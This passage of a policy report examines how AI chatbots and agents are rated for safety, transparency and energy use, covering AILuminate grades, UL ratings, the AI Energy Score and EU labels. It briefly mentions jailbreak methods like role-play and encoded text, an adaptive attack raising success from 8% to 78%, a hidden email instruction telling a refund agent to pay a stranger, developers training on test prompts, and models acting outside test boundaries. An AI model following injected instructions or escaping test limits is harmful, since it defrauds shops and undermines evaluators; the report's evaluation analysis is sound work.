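S* = score of the chatbot ÷ score of the reference

The reference comes from "accessible" models, which have fewer than 15 billion weights and relatively open licences. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their two scores. If the best two fail on 1.6% and 2.0% of prompts, the reference score is 2.0%, and the grades work out as follows:

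| Grade | Rule | Failure rate with a 2.0% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | Above 0.1%, up to 1.0% |
| Good | S* above 0.5 and below 1.5 | Above 1.0%, below 3.0% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | 3.0% to below 6.0% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6.0% or more |

Suppose three chatbots take the official test. The first fails on 0.9% of prompts, so its ratio is 0.9 ÷ 2.0, or 0.45, and its grade is Very Good. The second fails on 1.1%, for a ratio of 0.55 and a grade of Good. The third fails on 6.5%, for a ratio of 3.25 and a grade of Poor.

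The first two chatbots differ by only 24 answers out of 12,000, which could be chance. Yet the second gets the same grade as any chatbot with a failure rate of up to 2.9%.

Each category also gets its own grade, based on 1,000 prompts and a reference score for that category. These grades can matter more than the overall one. If all 108 of the first chatbot's harmful answers were about suicide and self-harm, it would have failed on 10.8% of the prompts in that category and still be graded Very Good overall. A school should therefore look at the category grades first.

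### What happens when the reference improves

Suppose that a year later two new small models fail on 0.5% and 0.7% of prompts. The reference score drops to 0.7%. If MLCommons regraded the three chatbots, which are no less safe than before, the first would have a ratio of 1.29 and fall to Good, and the second would have a ratio of 1.57 and fall to Fair. The third would still be Poor.

One outstanding model has less effect, because the reference uses the second-best score. If a single new model failed on 0.2% and the old leader still failed on 1.6%, the reference would fall only from 2.0% to 1.6%.

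MLCommons ties each official grade to a version of the benchmark. Under its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, a company that quotes a grade must give the version, the language, the exact system and the date it looked up the result. It may compare grades only within the same version and language. Once MLCommons retires a version, companies must label its results "obsolete" and unfit for safety decisions. A company that breaks the rules can lose the use of the AILuminate name, and its system can be banned permanently.

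A grade therefore has no separate expiry date and lasts as long as the benchmark version it came from. A shopper who sees one chatbot graded "Very Good" under one version and another graded "Good" under the next can't tell which fails less often.

### Published results and the judges' accuracy

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first grades, for 15 systems from 2024. None was Excellent. Four were Very Good: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE and Google's Gemma 2 9b. Eight were Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two systems from the French company Mistral were Fair, and OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included as a control, was Poor.

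Gemma is small enough to run on a good home computer, yet it got a better grade than GPT-4o, so the most capable model isn't necessarily the safest on this test. Both Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output, so a product can get a better grade than the model inside it.

Ghosh and colleagues identify judge error as the largest source of uncertainty observed so far, and a chatbot's error band can cover more than one grade. They tuned the judges to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so the judges raise many false alarms.

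The bias can still change a grade, though Ghosh and colleagues are partly right that it matters much less for grades because the same judges mark the reference. Suppose the judges catch every harmful answer but also flag 1% of the safe ones. If the reference really fails on 1.0% of prompts and a chatbot on 0.4%, the true ratio is 0.4 and the chatbot deserves Very Good. But the measured rates are 1.99% and 1.40%, so the ratio becomes 0.70 and the chatbot gets Good. Equal false alarm rates push every ratio towards one, which hides some of the difference between a safe chatbot and an average one.

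### Later versions: languages, attacks and agents

MLCommons released version 1.1 in February 2025, adding French (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). MLCommons has since concentrated on skilled attackers and AI agents, which the original version did not cover.

The original prompts don't represent an expert who keeps adjusting an attack until it works. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for such deliberate misuse. MLCommons first measures a system's ordinary safety, then repeats the test with attacks such as role-play, misdirection and encoded text. The drop in safety between the two tests is called the "resilience gap". Thirty-five of the 39 text systems got a lower grade under attack.

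The gap can mislead a buyer who sees it alone. A chatbot that gives harmful answers 1% of the time normally and 15% under attack has a gap of 14 points. One that goes from 40% to 45% has a gap of only 5 points, but it gives harmful answers far more often both before and after the attack.

The draft names no systems, so nobody can use it to choose a product yet. MLCommons also warns that the judges' error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It planned a full version for early 2026, but its benchmark overview still lists the draft.

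Agents need a different kind of test, because they take actions and a single answer reveals little about them. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, propose to grade an agent separately for each task, such as booking flights. The agent climbs through these levels:

| Level | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Early research suggests that it may be able to do the task |
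| R1, capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances |
| R2, bounded | It doesn't act outside the task |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | It protects confidential information, obeys its user and copes with unusual situations |
| R4, secure | Attackers can't compromise it or use it to do harm |
| R5, reliable | It behaves consistently and helpfully |

An agent has to reach the required standard at one level before anyone tests it at the next. MLCommons illustrates this with an invented agent, BodegaBot, which scores 90% for capability and 95% for staying within bounds. It scores only 23% for robustness, so it isn't eligible for the security test.

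The ladder saves money, since testing every agent on every property for thousands of tasks would be impossible. It also stops a high score on one property from making up for a failure on another. But McGregor and colleagues assume that people don't much care whether an agent is secure if it can't do its job. A company may install a mediocre agent anyway and give it access to customers' records, and the ladder would not show whether the agent leaks them. The real results so far, for tasks such as airline booking and retail orders, are evidence only for the lowest level.

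### UL's points for disclosure

UL Solutions announced its AI Model Transparency Benchmark in October 2024. Its staff score a product from 0 to 100 against 11 principles. SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions announces rating program to advance confidence in AI technology* gives the bands:

| Score | Rating | Meaning, according to UL |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | Not rated | Significant transparency issues |
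| 51–60 | Silver | Moderate transparency |
| 61–70 | Gold | High transparency |
| 71–80 | Platinum | Very high transparency |
| 81–100 | Diamond | Exceptional transparency |

According to UL Solutions' *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification*, the assessment mainly examines whether the maker discloses and describes its data, the system's architecture and how users give consent. It also covers areas such as security and deployment. A product that scores above 50 can carry a UL Verified Mark. Lenovo was the first maker of AI personal computers to earn a Diamond rating.

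Disclosure is useful because, for example, a hospital that knows which patients' records went into a diagnostic tool can check whether its own patients are similar. But a company could also earn a high rating for a harmful product by documenting it well. For example, the maker of a companion app for teenagers might document its training data, diagram the system clearly, explain consent in plain language, and accurately report that the app encourages disordered eating in one of every 50 conversations about food. If the app loses a few points on ethics and earns nearly all the rest, it could score 85 and be rated Diamond. A rival app that almost never encourages disordered eating, but whose maker keeps its data secret, might score 45 and get no rating.

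AILuminate counts encouragement of disordered eating as self-harm, so it could mark the first app down, provided a single prompt was enough to bring out the behaviour. UL's rating would still be accurate about transparency. But UL's announcement presents it as a rating of "transparency and trustworthiness", and a parent would probably take Diamond to mean that the app is safe.

UL's scale can also be compared with an academic one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI companies out of 100 on how open they are about their leading models. Stanford University (2025) reported an average of 40 among 13 companies, with the lowest group averaging around 15. The two scales measure different things, so their scores aren't equivalent. The academic index publishes its low scores, whereas a company that gets 50 or less from UL has no mark to display.

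### Relative and fixed thresholds

UL's thresholds are fixed, so a score of 81 earns Diamond whatever other companies score. Buyers can therefore compare ratings from different years, as long as UL keeps asking the same questions. But if companies learn what earns points and most of them reach 81, Diamond no longer helps buyers choose, and UL has to raise the threshold or add a band (a familiar problem with energy labels).

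AILuminate's relative thresholds tighten automatically as small open models improve. Because the reference is one of these models, at least two of them always earn Good or better, so no developer can claim that Good is out of reach. But the grade doesn't show how much harm remains. If the best small models failed on 20% of prompts, a chatbot that failed on 9% would be rated Very Good.

Excellent is the only AILuminate grade with a fixed threshold. It allows at most 12 harmful answers in 12,000, which MLCommons deliberately set beyond what any system had achieved. False alarms are a bigger problem for this grade because there is no reference to offset them. If the judges flag more than one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, even a chatbot that gives only safe answers will probably miss Excellent.

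The two kinds of threshold could eventually conflict. If the reference score fell to 0.02%, a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.08% would meet the rule for Excellent, but also the rule for Poor, because its rate would be four times the reference. That is a long way off, but a scheme owner who uses both kinds should decide in advance which takes precedence.

A label could avoid most of these problems by giving the failure rate next to the grade. Buyers could then see whether a chatbot had got worse or its competitors had got better.

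### Hidden and public tests

A developer that knew the 12,000 official prompts could train its chatbot to refuse those and little else. MLCommons therefore keeps them secret and holds others in reserve as replacements. Developers can use the practice set, which can also expose cheating. Both sets come from the same pool, so a chatbot should score about the same on each. One that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it.

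MLCommons can't guarantee that its hidden prompts stay secret, because many chatbots run only on their developers' servers and it has to send the prompts there to test them. It asks developers not to record the prompts, but a dishonest developer could keep a copy. The EU's Code of Practice similarly restricts what developers may do with evaluators' questions.

Hidden tests are also hard to contest. After an official test, the developer receives a grade report that doesn't list which answers failed. A developer who thinks the judges were wrong can write to MLCommons but can't point to a particular answer. Outside researchers can read the 1,200 published prompts but have to trust that the rest are as good.

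Anyone can repeat a public test and dispute the result, at least until developers have trained on the questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for named models but keeps the test items private. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own.

### Objections to the schemes

A chatbot that refused every request would break no rules and earn AILuminate's top grade. MLCommons accepts this but thinks such a system would be an outlier. It is probably right, but a developer is more likely to improve its grade by making the chatbot refuse many innocent questions about medicines or sex. The Artificial Analysis index, launched on 1 December 2026, addresses this by also scoring responses to harmless requests, though it gives more weight to refusals of harmful ones. It covers fewer kinds of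 harm than AILuminate and leaves out privacy and other areas where the right answer depends on context.

Cisco (2026) argues that AILuminate and similar benchmarks understate the risk from persistent users because they test one prompt at a time. Cisco sells AI security products, but MLCommons' own research supports the point. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval let software revise its attacks after each attempt, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons acknowledges this limitation, plans to test longer conversations in future versions, and advises buyers not to rely on AILuminate alone. The limitation is especially serious for self-harm, since a distressed teenager may talk to the same chatbot for weeks.

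MLCommons is equally open about the narrow scope of the benchmark, which doesn't test for bias or inaccurate medical advice and whose prompts and rules follow American cultural norms. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) describes it as a test for low-risk chat applications, so a hospital or a bank would need further tests. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of an earlier version found flaws that could have given people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to fix them. The reliability review of AILuminate that followed was not fully independent, because members of the MLCommons working group carried it out with UL Research Institutes, a non-profit related to UL Solutions.

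AILuminate's funding raises a similar doubt. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* thanks the benchmark's sponsors and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have taken part in the working group. Sponsors could also choose to have their systems included in the first published results. MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to its mission, that the process is open and that outside contractors write the prompts. It also sees little long-term incentive to cheat.

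These safeguards make it hard for one company to tilt the test against its rivals. They do less to prevent choices that would suit every developer, such as accepting a disclaimer in place of correct advice. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026), backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, announced a testing service for developers and a "risk label" for buyers who aren't specialists. If developers pay for the service, MLCommons will depend partly on the companies it grades, which could increase the pressure to make choices that suit them.

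UL's conflict of interest is more direct, because it wrote the scale, scores the products and awards the mark, and its customers are the manufacturers. Its service page offers to help them "strengthen the selling points" of their products. UL cites its reputation for scientific rigour and its experience with AI, which are reasons to expect careful work, though Gujarat's auditors were certified too. Although the scale rates transparency, the page doesn't list the 11 principles or the points for each, so an outsider can't use it to recalculate a score.

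UL Solutions (2025) also launched a separate safety certification service, which covers robustness, privacy, fairness and security as well as transparency. It awarded the first certificates in March 2026, to an energy-management system and a smart-building platform. A product can have a Diamond rating without this certificate, and a shopper who recognises the UL name may not know that there are two schemes.

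## Rating AI systems by energy use

Energy use looks like the easiest property of an AI system to rate because, unlike manipulation, it has an agreed unit. That unit is the watt-hour (Wh), enough energy to run a 10-watt bulb for six minutes. A scheme owner still has to decide which machines to count and what to measure the electricity against.

The AI Energy Score, a public rating, depends heavily on such choices. Salesforce launched it in early 2025 with Hugging Face, the AI company Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, and published ratings for 166 models.

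### How the AI Energy Score works

The project began with ten common tasks, including writing text, summarising, recognising speech and generating images, and rates models separately for each. Every task has 1,000 queries, drawn equally from three existing datasets. For text generation, the project also sorts models into three classes by the hardware they need. Class A models fit on one consumer graphics card and have up to about 20 billion weights. Class B models have up to about 66 billion weights and need one data-centre processor, and class C models need several. The project assigns stars by comparing each model only with others in its class.

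All official tests use the same graphics processor (GPU), Nvidia's H100. Software records the whole machine's electricity use, but only the GPU's share counts toward the result. The project runs the 1,000 queries ten times and reports the average in watt-hours per 1,000 queries.

The test sends queries one at a time, which keeps the comparison fair, but commercial services usually process many queries together. Hugging Face notes that this batching can make a model more efficient, so the test may rank a model too low if it gains a lot from batching.

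The AI Energy Score project awards stars by dividing the range between the lowest and highest energy use in a class into five equal intervals. Models in the lowest interval get five stars. In December 2025, its leaderboard listed 12 newly tested class A models for text generation, which used between 4.20 and 81.82 Wh per 1,000 queries. Each interval was (81.82 − 4.20) ÷ 5, or about 15.5 Wh wide, so any model that used less than 19.7 Wh got five stars. SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, used 18.35 Wh and narrowly qualified.

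A single inefficient model can raise the ratings of the others. The 81.82 Wh figure came from one IBM model, which used more than twice as much energy as the next-highest model. Without it, each slice would have been about 6 Wh wide, SmolLM3-3B would have had three stars, and Google's gemma-3-4b-pt, at 34.39 Wh, would have dropped from four stars to one.

According to its documentation, the project recalculates the stars at every update, about twice a year. But the published stars fit a different rule, in which each model is rated only against others tested on the same date. For example, Microsoft's phi-4 used 28.74 Wh in February 2025 and has one star, while gemma-3-4b-pt used more in December and has four. A buyer would do better to compare models by watt-hours than by stars.

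Developers of closed models can take part without handing over the model. They run a packaged copy of the test on their own H100s, upload the log files and attest that the results are accurate. This protects their secrets, but no outsider watches the test. Testing on H100s also suits some developers badly. Google, for example, runs Gemini on chips of its own design. The December 2025 leaderboard included no version of Claude or Gemini, and its only OpenAI models had open weights, so people couldn't use it to choose between the best-known chatbots.

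### Models that reason at length

The December 2025 update added a test for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Five class A models appear in both the ordinary text test and the reasoning test:

| Model | Text generation (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Reasoning (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 547 | 46 |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | 34.39 | 11,811 | 343 |
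| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.20 | 1,479 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,462 | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791 | 697 |

Output length probably explains much of the gap. AI World's *How output length shapes AI’s energy footprint* (2025) notes that reasoning models typically produce more tokens per answer. Differences between the two tests may also explain some of the gap.

Press reports gave very different averages for the same research. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) put the extra energy at 100 times, while the version Fortune (2025) carried a day later put it at 30. Individual ratios run from 46 to 697, so an average depends heavily on the models included and the method of calculation, and neither number is much use for choosing a model.

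Energy use also depends on the effort setting. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used 1,136 Wh per 1,000 queries at low effort and 5,512 Wh at high effort, so a label that names the model but not the setting could be wrong by a factor of nearly five. The much larger gpt-oss-120b used 5,313 Wh at low effort, slightly less than the smaller model at high effort. The larger model has two stars at that setting and the smaller one has four at high effort, because they belong to different classes.

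### Per token, per query or per completed task

Energy per token is easy to measure, but it makes systems that give long answers look more efficient than they are. Suppose one system uses 0.002 Wh per token and answers in 200 tokens, while another uses 0.001 Wh per token and answers in 1,000. The second system uses half as much energy per token, but it uses 1.0 Wh per answer, compared with 0.4 Wh for the first.

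Energy per query avoids this problem but treats a wrong answer as equal to a right one. Suppose system A uses 1.0 Wh per answer and is right 90% of the time, while system B uses 0.4 Wh and is right 30% of the time. Dividing energy by accuracy gives the energy per correct answer:

A: 1.0 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 Wh

B: 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33 Wh

System B uses much less energy per query than System A but more per correct answer. To use less per correct answer, B would need to be right more than 36% of the time, which it might manage on easier questions. If B were right 80% of the time and A 95%, B would use 0.50 Wh per correct answer and A 1.05 Wh. The result therefore depends on the tasks as much as on the system, and a school and an engineering firm could reasonably prefer different systems.

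The calculation also assumes that users notice wrong answers and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a system may repeat the same mistake every time, and an unnoticed error about a drug dose could harm a patient, which matters more than the wasted electricity. A label therefore needs to report accuracy separately, even when the energy figure already takes it into account.

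The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) describes software and a public leaderboard for measuring the electricity that models use to complete tasks. According to ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026), version 3 of the leaderboard added problem solving with reasoning, and tests on Nvidia's newer B200 processors as well as the H100. Measuring energy per task works well where a computer can mark the answer, as in mathematics, but less well for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

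### How much of the machinery to include

A processor-only figure leaves out much of the electricity that an answer needs. The AI Energy Score offers a formula for estimating the rest:

total energy = (GPU + CPU + memory + networking + storage) × PUE

The CPU is the computer's general-purpose processor. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so multiplying by it accounts for cooling and power losses. If an answer takes 0.30 Wh on the GPU and 0.10 Wh on the other equipment, and the PUE is 1.2, the total is 0.48 Wh, which is 60% more than the GPU figure.

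Both figures are useful. The processor-only figure helps a buyer who will run the model on her own machines, because it excludes the effects of how someone else's data centre is run. A buyer of a finished online service needs the larger figure.

Training energy is harder to include because the amount per answer depends on how many answers the model gives in its lifetime, which nobody knows at launch. Training that took 10 gigawatt-hours adds 1 Wh to each answer if the model gives 10 billion answers, and 0.1 Wh if it gives 100 billion. The AI Energy Score leaves training out and notes that checking training energy often means trusting the developer's data. A scheme could publish training energy as a separate total, which doesn't require guessing future use.

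An AI system's carbon emissions and water use depend on where it runs. The AI Energy Score gives 402 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour for electricity from an efficient gas plant, so an answer that needs 1 Wh would cause about 0.4 grams of emissions. On a grid with an eighth of that carbon intensity, the same answer would cause about 0.05 grams. Water use varies with the cooling system, and evaporating water to cool a data centre can save electricity. A model's label should therefore give its energy use, while an online service's label could add carbon and water figures for the places where it runs.

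### Companies' own figures

Some developers have published energy figures for their own products, but each counted different things. The figures date from mid-2025, and the products have changed a great deal since.

| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt in the Gemini app | 400-token answer from its Le Chat assistant | Average ChatGPT query |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given | 0.34 Wh |
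| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | Not given |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml | About 0.3 ml |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is more than 170 times Google's, but the companies counted different things, so these ratios don't show how much more polluting Mistral's assistant is. Google credited itself with the clean electricity it buys and counted only the water that cools its data centres. Mistral commissioned a life-cycle study, which also covers effects such as those of making the hardware. A company can therefore look worse because its disclosure is more thorough.

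Google's energy figure covers its AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines held in reserve, and data-centre overhead. It excludes training and the user's own device. Google also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh for active AI chips alone. A competitor that used just as much electricity but counted only its active chips could appear more than twice as efficient.

A median describes a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts can badly underestimate total energy use. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth, which asks for long research, uses 20 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is 2.18 Wh. OpenAI's figure is weaker evidence than Google's because Sam Altman gave it in a blog post without explaining which equipment or queries it covered.

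### ISO's work and the EU AI Act

International standards don't yet settle these choices. ISO/IEC 21031, published in 2024, gives a formula for the carbon intensity of software:

carbon intensity = (E × I + M) ÷ R

Here E is the energy used, I is the carbon emitted per unit of electricity, M is a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is a unit such as one user or one query. The standard doesn't let companies subtract carbon offsets. But it lets them choose R, so two developers can follow it and still publish figures that can't be compared. ISO and IEC then published ISO/IEC TR 20226, a technical report on the environmental effects of AI, in 2025. Technical reports set no requirements, so it provides neither a pass mark nor a scale.

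The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. This duty doesn't require them to tell buyers. Developers who don't know the energy figure can base it on computing resources, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Parliament originally wanted stronger requirements, but according to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), negotiators weakened the environmental provisions, particularly on the energy that models consume in use.

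The Code of Practice weakens the duty further. Its documentation form excuses a developer that lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider", as the Green Software Foundation points out. A developer that rents its computers could therefore omit the energy figure and would have little reason to press the provider for the data.

A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code contradicted the AI Act. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but can't overrule them, closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026 and announced the result in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

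The European Commission has been studying how to measure AI's energy use. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the Commission asked developers, business users and suppliers what data they could get on training and use, and which performance measures were suitable. The answers will also help it design a possible energy and emissions label. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act. The Commission could presumably support a voluntary label, but a compulsory one would probably need a new law.

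### A label for data centres

The EU is further ahead with a label for data centres. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) describes the scheme, which the Commission proposed in September. It would give an A to G grade to the roughly 770 data centres with a capacity above 500 kilowatts, with the first labels expected in 2027. A data centre could buy annual green certificates to cover electricity from coal or gas, so a good label wouldn't guarantee that it ran on clean power at any given hour. This year, only half of these data centres supplied the figures they already had to report.

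The data centre label would be a poor substitute for a label for AI systems. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised an early draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment. That draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), based energy classes on power usage effectiveness (PUE), with class A for a PUE of 1.15 or less and class B for a PUE above 1.15 and up to 1.25.

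Suppose a data centre uses 100 units of energy for computing and 15 for cooling and other overhead. Its PUE, which is total energy divided by computing energy, is 1.15, which earns an A. Its owner then switches to a more efficient AI model, which halves the computing energy to 50. Overhead falls only to 10, because some of the cooling equipment runs regardless. The building now uses 60 units instead of 115, but its PUE rises to 1.20 and its rating drops to B.

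### How the appliance label filled up

The EU has graded household appliances on energy efficiency for decades. As products improved, regulators added the classes A+, A++ and A+++ above A. The European Commission (2021) explained that classes below D became virtually empty and that shoppers found the difference between two and three plus signs less obvious. In March 2021, fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions returned to a plain A-to-G scale. Some A+++ products became B or C, though they used no more electricity than before.

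The new class A was supposed to start empty and take at least ten years to attract a majority of models. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) found that fridges, dishwashers and several other products had largely kept to this plan. But 90% of registered washing machine models had reached class A within six years. BEUC's *The new energy label back to the A-G scale!* (2017), a factsheet from the European consumer organisation, used televisions as an example of a fast-moving product for which both A and B should start empty. But nine years later, a quarter of display models were still in class G, apparently in part because people wanted bigger and sharper screens.

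Regulators misjudged washing machines and televisions, so a scheme owner is unlikely to predict where AI will be in ten years. Energy use could rise or fall, since models may become more efficient while users switch to longer reasoning. BEUC described a rule that triggers a new scale once 30% of products are in class A, or 50% are in A and B together. A trigger like this suits AI better than a fixed date, but only if the scheme owner can act on it quickly. The 2019 revision of EU labels took four to five years, and an AI developer might replace its models several times in that period.

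The AI Energy Score's scale is due to be recalculated at every update, so buyers won't be able to compare old results with new ones. AILuminate's relative grades have the same drawback. Printing the year and the watt-hours beside the grade would help.

A crowded top class can also mean that the label worked. The Commission cites an International Energy Agency estimate that performance requirements and labels together make new appliances improve two to three times as fast.

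Manufacturers mostly declare their own results for the appliance label, and ratings of closed AI models could be unreliable if they worked the same way. In one EU-funded project, 43% of 265 products tested in laboratories performed worse than their declared figures allowed. Inspectors had deliberately picked product groups where they expected trouble, so the rate across the whole market is probably lower. Still, a manufacturer's word alone is weak protection, as the old Energy Star programme also showed. A laboratory test costs €1,000 to €10,000 for a typical appliance. Spot checks on AI could be affordable too if developers had to give testers a way to measure the running system.

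### One grade, two grades or none

One argument for including energy in a single overall grade is that buyers rarely read past the largest symbol. The Commission's survey of more than 20,000 recent buyers partly supports this. 62% said they had used the main energy information at the top of the appliance label, but only 37% had also used the smaller symbols below it, such as a washing machine's noise level. An energy figure printed beside a safety grade might get as little attention as those smaller symbols.

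A single grade for safety and energy use lets a saving in electricity make up for a safety failure. Suppose safety counts for 80% of the grade and energy for 20%. A chatbot that scores 60 for safety and 100 for energy gets 68 overall, which ranks it above a safer one that scores 80 for safety and 15 for energy and gets 67. A parent who picks the first chatbot uses less electricity, but the chatbot is more likely to give a distressed child dangerous advice. These harms fall on different people, and no weighting makes reducing one compensate for the other. Minimum scores in each area would prevent the worst trade-offs, but a developer could still make smaller ones above the minimum.

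If a grade combined energy use with safety, a developer might get a better grade by removing safeguards. A filter that checks every answer is often another model, which also uses electricity. Longer reasoning uses more energy too, but it may help a system recognize dangerous requests. A chatbot that refuses everything would use very little energy per query, though it would do badly on energy per completed task.

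Others would leave energy out of an AI rating. Safety evaluators may have no special skill in metering electricity, and a business that pays per token already bears some of the energy cost. Business buyers can also ask developers for energy data, and the AI Energy Score publishes template contract clauses for doing so. This argument is weaker for consumers, because someone with a free account or a flat monthly subscription pays the same for a short answer as for a long one and can't negotiate a contract with the developer.

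A separate energy grade beside the safety grade seems the best of these options for consumer products, even if fewer people read it. Both grades should come from the same version of the product, with the same filters and effort setting. Otherwise a developer could submit a low-energy version for the energy test and a safer one for the safety test.

Even a good energy grade would be a poor guide to AI's total demand for electricity. If the energy per answer halves and people ask for three times as many answers, the total rises by 50%. Appliances are less prone to this, because few households buy a second fridge when fridges become more efficient. A company, however, can run thousands of AI agents once they are cheap enough. Mereu reports that EU data centres used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use 114 by 2030. Those totals depend on both how much people use AI and how efficient it is.

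The European Commission attributes about 27% of the energy savings from appliances to the energy label and most of the savings to minimum standards that keep inefficient products off the market. It is consulting on such standards for data centres until 14 December, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Large AI developers could also publish the total electricity that their models use each year. Buyers might ignore that figure, but governments would use it to plan power stations.

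## What a rating standard would have to specify

A scheme owner has to make several decisions before anyone can rate an AI product, including whether energy use gets its own grade. An example makes the others easier to follow. Suppose a company called Larch sells an AI agent that answers messages from online shops' customers. The agent can look up orders, send emails and issue refunds of up to €100 without staff approval. It runs on a language model that Larch rents from a frontier developer, and Larch wants a star rating to show to shops.

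### The version and set-up to test

The scheme owner has to decide exactly what Larch should submit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, and the budget for the test, because these can change the result. OpenAI cites a cyber test by AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

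OpenAI also says the test set-up should match the claim. To find the most a system can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness a capable user would build. To compare systems, they should keep the tasks, marking and budget the same, and use either one harness or a standard set of them. To test safeguards, they should attack them as hard as a realistic adversary would.

OpenAI's advice on comparisons was about frontier models, where a shared harness helps to isolate the model's contribution. But a shop buys Larch's harness along with the model, so testing the model in a standard harness would not show whether Larch's refund tool works. For finished products, the tester should therefore keep each product's own harness and use the same customers, orders and marking rules for all of them.

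A rating standard could adopt OpenAI's advice on attacks almost unchanged and require reporting the expected cost of each successful attack as well as the success rate. Suppose a trick gets an undeserved €80 refund in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs a fraudster 10 cents. He needs 50 attempts on average, so each refund costs him about €5. An agent that resists 98% of attacks may still be worth attacking, unless the shop notices the earlier failed attempts.

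Testers should leave Larch's safeguards on, because shops will use the agent with them on. In August, OpenAI (2026) warned that some outside cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards and so don't show how public products ordinarily behave. It also described incidents at two testing partners in which models had acted outside the boundaries of a test. A tester of refund agents should therefore use invented customers and an isolated copy of the payment system.

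Each shop will also write its own refund policy and choose its own settings. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) recommends that conclusions about riskier uses of AI apply to one specific deployment. That would be more accurate, but Larch would need a separate assessment for every shop. A cheaper approach is to rate the standard installation and list the settings a shop can change without losing the rating.

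The shop would still have to do some checking. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on testing AI, distinguishes verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits a particular use. A rating can cover verification, but only a florist can judge whether the agent suits a shop whose flowers spoil too quickly to be returned.

The scheme owner should not let Larch decide what the test covers. AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. If the rating standard also left this open, Larch could submit the part of its system that answers questions and leave out the part that pays refunds. The rating standard should require the test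 to cover every tool in the standard installation.

### Which areas to score

There is a case for and against including each of seven areas:

| Area | Example of a test | For including it | Against including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The agent decides difficult refund requests under a written policy | Correct decisions are what the shop is paying for | A shop can test this itself on its own past requests |
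| Misuse | A customer lies about a missing parcel | A trick that works on one shop may work on every shop with the same agent | Customers also deceive human staff, and shops have other fraud checks |
| Security | An email contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger | Few shops have the skill to test for this | New attacks appear quickly, so a score soon goes out of date |
| Privacy | Someone asks for another customer's address | The people at risk did not choose the agent | Much depends on how the shop stores its data |
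| Fairness | The same request arrives under different names | One customer can't see how the agent treated the others | Small differences take many trials to detect |
| Effects on users | A customer with a valid claim hesitates, and testers see whether the agent pressures her to drop it | The shop may profit from the harm | Nobody has agreed how to measure pressure |
| Energy | Testers meter the electricity for each correctly handled request | Shops rarely see this figure | Larch may be unable to get it from the developer of its model |

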